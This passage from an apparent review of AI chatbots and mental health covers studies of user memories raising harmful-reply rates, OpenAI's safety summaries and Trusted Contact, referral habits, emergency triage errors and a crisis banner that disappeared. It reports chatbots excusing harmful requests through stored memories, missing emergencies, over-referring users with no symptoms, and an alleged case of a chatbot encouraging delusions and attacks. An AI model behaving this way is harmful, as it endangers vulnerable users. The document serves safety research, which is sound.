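| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 25–29% | 5% | 11–17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 27–30% | 16% | 17–22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 20–25% | 4% | 10–20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14–22% | 2% | 6–12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21–31% | 1% | 20–40% |

The ranges cover the five memory systems. Depending on the model and the system, memories raised the overall rate by 15.8% to 243.7% relative to its original level. The models had the same general instructions with and without memories, so the memories must have caused the increase. This is a stronger result than the earlier finding that memory profiles increase sycophancy, because those profiles came with an extra instruction to personalise the answer.

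Guo and colleagues then added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as depression, loneliness, disease or money trouble. Harmful replies became more common mainly when the theme matched the request. A memory on the same subject seems to provide a plausible reason for the request. When the researchers reworded the harmful requests to fit each user's life, harmful replies increased most for a user who had lost close relatives and friends and relied heavily on the chatbot for emotional support.

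In the eating disorder study, by contrast, information about the user made replies safer. The results may differ because some information signals danger more clearly. If a user has said "I'm relapsing", a question about losing weight is clearly dangerous. A note that a user has been talking about her late husband doesn't clearly mark her next question as dangerous, and may even make it seem understandable. The studies also used different models. Guo and colleagues tested mostly older ones, and newer models may be less susceptible to the effect.

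In psychiatric use, an ordinary fact about the user could make a harmful request look reasonable. If a product has saved a note that a woman is starting a travel company, her request at four in the morning for help with remortgaging her flat looks like normal business. Without the note, a cautious model might have asked what the money was for. This example is an extrapolation, because the test used openly harmful questions, while her request is harmful only because of her mental state.

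### OpenAI's safety summaries

The closest thing to a safety history in a widely used product is a ChatGPT feature that carries warning signs from one chat to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes the feature. When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a separate model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note, which OpenAI calls a "safety summary". ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. The notes are not meant for general personalisation or long-term memory.

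For example, a man might write on Monday that he has been thinking about killing himself. On Wednesday he opens a new chat and asks an ordinary-looking question about a medicine. If ChatGPT has a summary of Monday's conversation, it can leave out dangerous details and ask how he is. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use the summaries this way. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier conversation to consider, and for how long.

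OpenAI tested the changes on difficult invented cases in which the danger became clear only across several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe replies improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In tests of a single long conversation, the gains were 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others.

The announcement doesn't give the starting rates, so it is impossible to tell how often ChatGPT still fails. If the gains are relative to the earlier rate, the new rate depends heavily on the old one:

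| Safe replies before (assumed) | After a 39% gain | After a 52% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 30% |
| 40% | 56% | 61% |
| 60% | 83% | 91% |

ChatGPT previously gave the intended reply in less than about two thirds of cases if OpenAI's 52% gain is relative, and in less than half if OpenAI meant percentage points.

OpenAI also scored the summaries themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Errors matter because ChatGPT may treat a summary as true. An average of 4.34 could mean that two thirds of the summaries had a small flaw, or that about one in six received the lowest score and the rest were perfect. The announcement does not say which, or whether users can read and correct a summary. In ordinary conversations, testers had no meaningful preference between replies with and without summaries, which suggests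 that the summaries don't make everyday replies worse.

The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or mania in themselves. A man who plans to attack the neighbours he believes are poisoning him might trigger one. A woman who has slept three hours and wants to register a company probably would not, nor would someone who is slowly becoming convinced that ChatGPT has chosen him. The last two could benefit most from a record across conversations, because each chat may look harmless. But their summaries would be harder to write, because a belief or a burst of energy is more ambiguous than a statement about suicide.

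OpenAI does not appear to have extended the summaries to these conditions since May. In the announcement, it named biology and cyber safety as areas where it might try similar methods. Its later mental health work includes a public benchmark of realistic conversations, developed with more than 80 experts and described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The benchmark measures the quality of replies and doesn't give ChatGPT any history of the user.

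### What makes a piece of history useful

The effect of instructions is the easiest to isolate. Guo and colleagues had models look for memories that might excuse a harmful request, then added a reminder not to use personal information as a justification. Harmful replies from GPT-4o-mini fell by about 27% on average, although the memories stayed the same. With two of the three memory systems tested, the chatbot remained about as good at using personal information for ordinary purposes. OpenAI also gave safety summaries a specific use by training the model to respond to them with more caution. In Yildirim's test, the models received a sentence about a mental health condition without guidance on how to use it, and they became more cautious about harmless tasks too.

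It also matters what the history records, and accuracy is not enough. Every memory in Guo and colleagues' test was true of the invented user. A useful record identifies a danger that the current message doesn't show, such as an eating disorder. A record can do harm if it presents a suspicion as a fact or gives an innocent reason for something risky. For example, an automatic note can describe a patient's travel company as an exciting project when her own plan lists it as the way her last two episodes began.

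There is less evidence on whether it matters who selects the history. Kempermann and colleagues compared users' choices with professionals' choices, but the choices were too similar to show much. No one seems to have compared a model's replies to the same fact worded by a patient, a clinician and a memory system. Who selects the history may matter mainly because it determines what gets recorded, since software can pick out details without recognizing which ones are signs of illness.

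At present, the chatbot itself seems to select most of what it remembers about a user. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports on a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, most of which the AI had started by itself. The entries often contained psychological or other personal information, even though OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unasked. Some of the people Purohit and Heuer interviewed imagined connecting a chatbot to other sources, such as a wearable device or their clinical notes. Either could supply facts that a user in a manic episode might leave out, such as how long she slept.

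## Directing users to clinicians and to people they trust

A chatbot can't examine a user, prescribe medication or visit her, however much it knows about her history, but it can direct her to someone who can. Most chatbots already do this in some form, often by suggesting that she speak to a professional.

### What a useful referral contains

Suppose it is three in the morning, and the woman who suspects her neighbours has been awake for two nights and has stopped drinking. "Consider speaking to a mental health professional" is sound advice, but it doesn't tell her what she can do now. A more useful reply might be: "You haven't slept for two nights and you've stopped drinking, so please see someone today. If you're in England, you can ring 111 now and choose the mental health option. Shall we work out what you'll say?"

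This reply matches the urgency of her situation, names a service that exists where she lives, and suggests a step she can take immediately. A referral can fail if any of these is missing, for example if it gives an American suicide line to someone in Nairobi, or sends someone who needs help tonight to a therapist with a four-month waiting list.

The reason a chatbot gives for seeing a clinician can also affect whether the user goes. A person with psychosis may refuse to see anyone about her delusions but agree to see a doctor about her sleep.

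### Which models refer, and to whom

*Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models, most of them small, refer users to mental health professionals, other healthcare professionals or helplines. The researchers wrote 840 short messages based on two standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety. The messages covered 42 symptoms, each at four levels from absent to severe. For insomnia, they ranged from "I've been sleeping well" to lying awake for a long time in the middle of the night. The researchers used another model to identify referrals in the replies, and its labels closely matched a human rater's.

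All eight models referred users much more often for a mild symptom than for none. As symptoms became more severe, referral rates rose further in some models but barely changed in others. Every model also recommended help to a user who had said only "My energy levels have not changed much".

The models differed most in their use of helplines:

| Model | Helplines across all messages | Referrals when the message implied suicidal thoughts |
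|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-7B | More often | Always both a helpline and a mental health professional |
| GPT-5-Mini | More often | Always a helpline, rarely a mental health professional |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rarely | Often both |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B | Rarely | A mental health professional more often than a helpline |

Physical symptoms such as a pounding heart led to more referrals to doctors, while sadness or hopelessness led to more referrals to therapists and helplines. This is mostly sensible because a pounding heart can have a physical cause.

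Users could easily overlook the helplines. On average, the helpline number appeared two thirds of the way through the reply, and in Gemma's replies about 885 words came before it. Nearly all the helplines served only the United States, England, Canada or Australia, although some models asked where the user lived.

Benson and colleagues compared this behaviour with guidelines for mental health first aid, which teach ordinary people to support a friend until professional help is available. The guidelines warn against overwhelming the person with information or attempting a diagnosis. The models suggested a diagnosis in 23.5% of sampled replies. The researchers don't treat a higher referral rate as better, because a reply can refer someone who doesn't need a referral.

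### Earlier messages and role-play

The researchers then added text before the same messages to see whether it changed the referrals:

| What came before the symptom | Change in how often models referred the user |
|---|---|
| An earlier message showing depression or anxiety | Up in two models, down in one, no clear change in five |
| A similar message from someone coping well | Down in six models, no clear change in two |
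| An instruction to play a fictional character | Down in all eight models, by more than half in most |

Earlier signs of distress had surprisingly little effect on the models' referrals, although some models may already have been referring most users. The drop in referrals after a message from someone coping well is easier to defend.

Role-play reduced referrals even for the most severe symptoms. The study covered only depression and anxiety, so the size of the effect in psychosis is unknown. In role-play, a model may not be able to tell whether a sad message is part of the story. But one of the chat-log donors fell in love with a character the chatbot was playing, so a user can come to take the role-play seriously while the model still treats it as fiction.

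### Judging how urgent a case is

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on SIM-VAIL, tested whether chatbots can tell an emergency from a problem that can wait. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* used 112 invented cases, including psychosis, mania, eating disorders and drug use. For each case, the chatbot received one long message containing every relevant fact and chose one of four levels of urgency.

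| Correct level | Chatbots chose it | Chatbots chose a more urgent level |
|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46% | 54% |
| Assessment within a week | 20% | 80% |
| Assessment within 24–48 hours | 52% | 48% |
| Emergency care now | 94% | – |

The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24–48 hours instead. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed none. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B accounted for 14 of the 23 misses.

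Several of the missed cases involved no suicidal plan or violence. One was an architect with psychotic mania who was selling his assets and announcing a delusional venture to his professional contacts. Two chatbots said he could wait a day or two for care, one partly because he was not suicidal or violent. In that time he could lose his savings and his career. Llama also said a man could wait up to 48 hours after he had tried to force his way into a neighbour's home with a hunting knife.

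All the other errors overstated the urgency. GPT-5.4 missed no emergencies but chose the right level only 43% of the time. Sending people to hospital unnecessarily wastes their time and the hospital's, and may lead them to ignore the next warning. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguity in the cases, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency fairly well. When the researchers adjusted each chatbot's thresholds between levels, average accuracy rose from 51% to 68% without any chatbot missing more emergencies.

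This test left out the hardest part of triage, because the messages gave the chatbot everything it needed. About a quarter of them were written as if from a friend or relative, who could describe things the patient might not notice. But the woman with the night-train idea would ask only about remortgaging her flat.

### A crisis banner that disappeared

Extra information can also make a chatbot less likely to direct a user to help. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, can display a "Help is available" banner with a link to the American suicide line. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it with messages about a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the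 researchers added normal blood test results.

The blood tests were accurate but had no bearing on his risk of suicide. ChatGPT still told him to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, but did not give him the quickest route to help. In a further test of 14 suicidal messages, the banner appeared for only four. It appeared more reliably for a person who had not thought of a method than for people who had, the opposite of what a clinician would want.

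Replies can also recommend care but leave out other things a person in crisis needs. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, raters judged the crisis response complete in 40% of ChatGPT's replies to crisis cases, 27% of Gemini's and 13% of those from the Chinese chatbot Doubao. Each percentage is based on only 30 replies.

### Whether users follow the advice

None of these studies measured whether anyone sought help, because the users were invented. The closest evidence comes from automated triage in general medicine. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, describes one study in which 53% of the patients whom a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. In another, 60% of those advised to seek more urgent care than they needed intended to follow the advice, but there were only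 ten people in that group.

People with psychosis or mania may be less likely to follow a referral, since many don't think they are ill. A referral can also discourage later disclosures. *The Parallel Consultation* describes interviews in which some users felt rejected by a chatbot's safety messages at their lowest point. One began to censor their messages. If that is common, a model that refers people too readily could get less information from the users it is meant to protect.

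In a trial, researchers could randomly vary the wording of referrals and then ask consenting users whether they had contacted anyone. Until someone does this, the number of referrals a chatbot makes is weak evidence of how many people it helps.

### Legal duties to refer

Benson and colleagues note that recent policy in New York and California emphasises referral as a safeguard. Both states require operators of "companion" chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including directing them to crisis services. It is less clear whether these laws cover general-purpose products, because the laws' definitions centre on a chatbot's capacity for a continuing, human-like relationship. ChatGPT with memory might qualify, although people also use it for practical tasks such as fixing spreadsheets. The duties concern suicide and self-harm, so operators would not have to refer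 someone who is manic or deluded but not suicidal.

### How Trusted Contact works

A referral depends on the user to act on it. OpenAI began rolling out a feature on 7 May 2026 that can instead alert somebody else. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, it works like this:

1. **Nomination.** An adult user chooses one other adult in the settings and enters that person's email address and, ideally, phone number.
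2. **Acceptance.** The person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. The feature is inactive until then.
3. **Automated detection.** Software looks for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. If it finds any, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
4. **Human review.** A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
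5. **Notice.** If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and asking them to check in. It contains no chat content.

ChatGPT's optional trusted contact feature extends an alert system for parents of teenage users. According to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, OpenAI introduced that system in September 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. OpenAI rejected their accusations.

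Trusted Contact doesn't cover psychosis or mania. Its launch announcement refers to self-harm and its help page to suicide. A user could therefore become convinced over three weeks that ChatGPT has chosen him, and his contact would hear nothing. heise online describes a lawsuit in which a father alleges that Gemini drew his adult son into a delusional relationship, encouraged armed attacks and contributed to his suicide. If Gemini had had a similar alert system, it might have responded only once the son mentioned suicide. A patient's own plan could set an earlier trigger, such as two nights without sleep, but no chatbot company is known to run alerts on that basis.

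### False alarms, missed cases and distrusted relatives

Human review should prevent some false alarms, such as a notice about a novelist writing a suicide scene. It also limits how many cases OpenAI can handle. OpenAI's figures imply that roughly 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in a hundred of them had a trusted contact and the software flagged each once that week, reviewers would receive about 70 cases an hour, day and night. The real number could be much lower, because few people may have enrolled and the software may flag only the most serious conversations.

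Some evidence suggests that the parental alerts miss cases. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports on a test by the American organisation Common Sense Media, whose findings OpenAI disputed. The two alerts give a miss rate only if all 450 prompts warranted one, and alerts for adults might work differently, but the result is a reason to test Trusted Contact independently.

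A person also has to set up the feature before it can help. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) points out that this may be difficult for someone already in crisis. A clinician could go through the settings with a patient while the patient is well, perhaps when they write a relapse plan together.

Choosing a contact is especially delicate for someone with paranoid delusions. Suppose a man nominates his sister in January and by May believes she is poisoning him. If he then mentions suicide, ChatGPT will tell him that it may contact her, which he could take as proof that she and ChatGPT are working together. He can remove her in his settings, and may well do so just as he starts to need her. Notifying her secretly would be worse, because if he found out, he might never trust her or ChatGPT again. He could instead nominate a friend or a peer-support worker who is less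 likely to become part of the delusion. Some people are in danger from a relative or partner, and even a notice without chat content would tell an abuser too much.

### Why patients don't mention chatbots

A clinician who sees a patient after a referral may not know that the patient has been using a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation* cites a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 in which 63.3% of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. Chatbot users were more likely than other young people to have discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months, so many of them probably had a chance to mention it.

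Clinicians often don't ask about chatbot use, because such questions are not yet a standard part of a first appointment. Patients may also fear being judged, as Sarma acknowledges in UCSF's article on chat logs. A patient who thinks only the chatbot understands him has another reason to keep quiet, because his doctor might tell him to stop using it.

Au Yeung and colleagues have proposed questions for clinicians to ask about chatbot use, and *The Parallel Consultation* adds advice on how to ask them. The clinician can begin by saying that many people now use ChatGPT for support, then ask whether the patient has tried it. Asking what was helpful before raising concerns makes an honest answer more likely, and the clinician should raise the subject again at later visits. The review also recommends asking both what the patient typed and what the chatbot concluded, because a patient who says ChatGPT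 suggested he has bipolar disorder may have given it a list of bipolar symptoms. But the review found no validated screening questions, so nobody knows which wording identifies the most cases.

### Reading the chats with consent

Some clinicians invite patients to bring their chats to an appointment. The chats can correct a wrong guess about what the chatbot did. *The Parallel Consultation* describes a 33-year-old man with schizophrenia who had been stable on medication and began asking ChatGPT about safety at home. He came to read its generic advice as personal warnings, stopped his antipsychotic and relapsed. The replies were ordinary, but a doctor who heard only that "ChatGPT warned him" might blame a sycophantic reply. The useful treatment was to discuss how he had interpreted the replies and restart his medication. A more cautious chatbot might have given him more warnings, which he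 could also have misread.

Chats could also show when a belief first appeared, whether the chatbot advised against a medicine, and how many nights the patient was typing at 4 a.m. Sarma hopes the planned study at UCSF and Stanford will find signs in the logs that predict a crisis, which companies could use to decide when to restrict access or, for children, alert a parent.

Reading a patient's entire chat logs would be impractical. The 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had about 20,000 messages each. At ten seconds a message, one person's logs would take more than 50 hours to read. The patient and clinician could instead read the messages from the week before the episode, or the conversation that persuaded the patient to stop a medicine.

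The patient should be free to refuse, and to leave out conversations about other people. A man who believes he is under surveillance may find even the request frightening, particularly while he is acutely ill. His doctor can wait until he is better and, in the meantime, ask him to describe one conversation that mattered to him.
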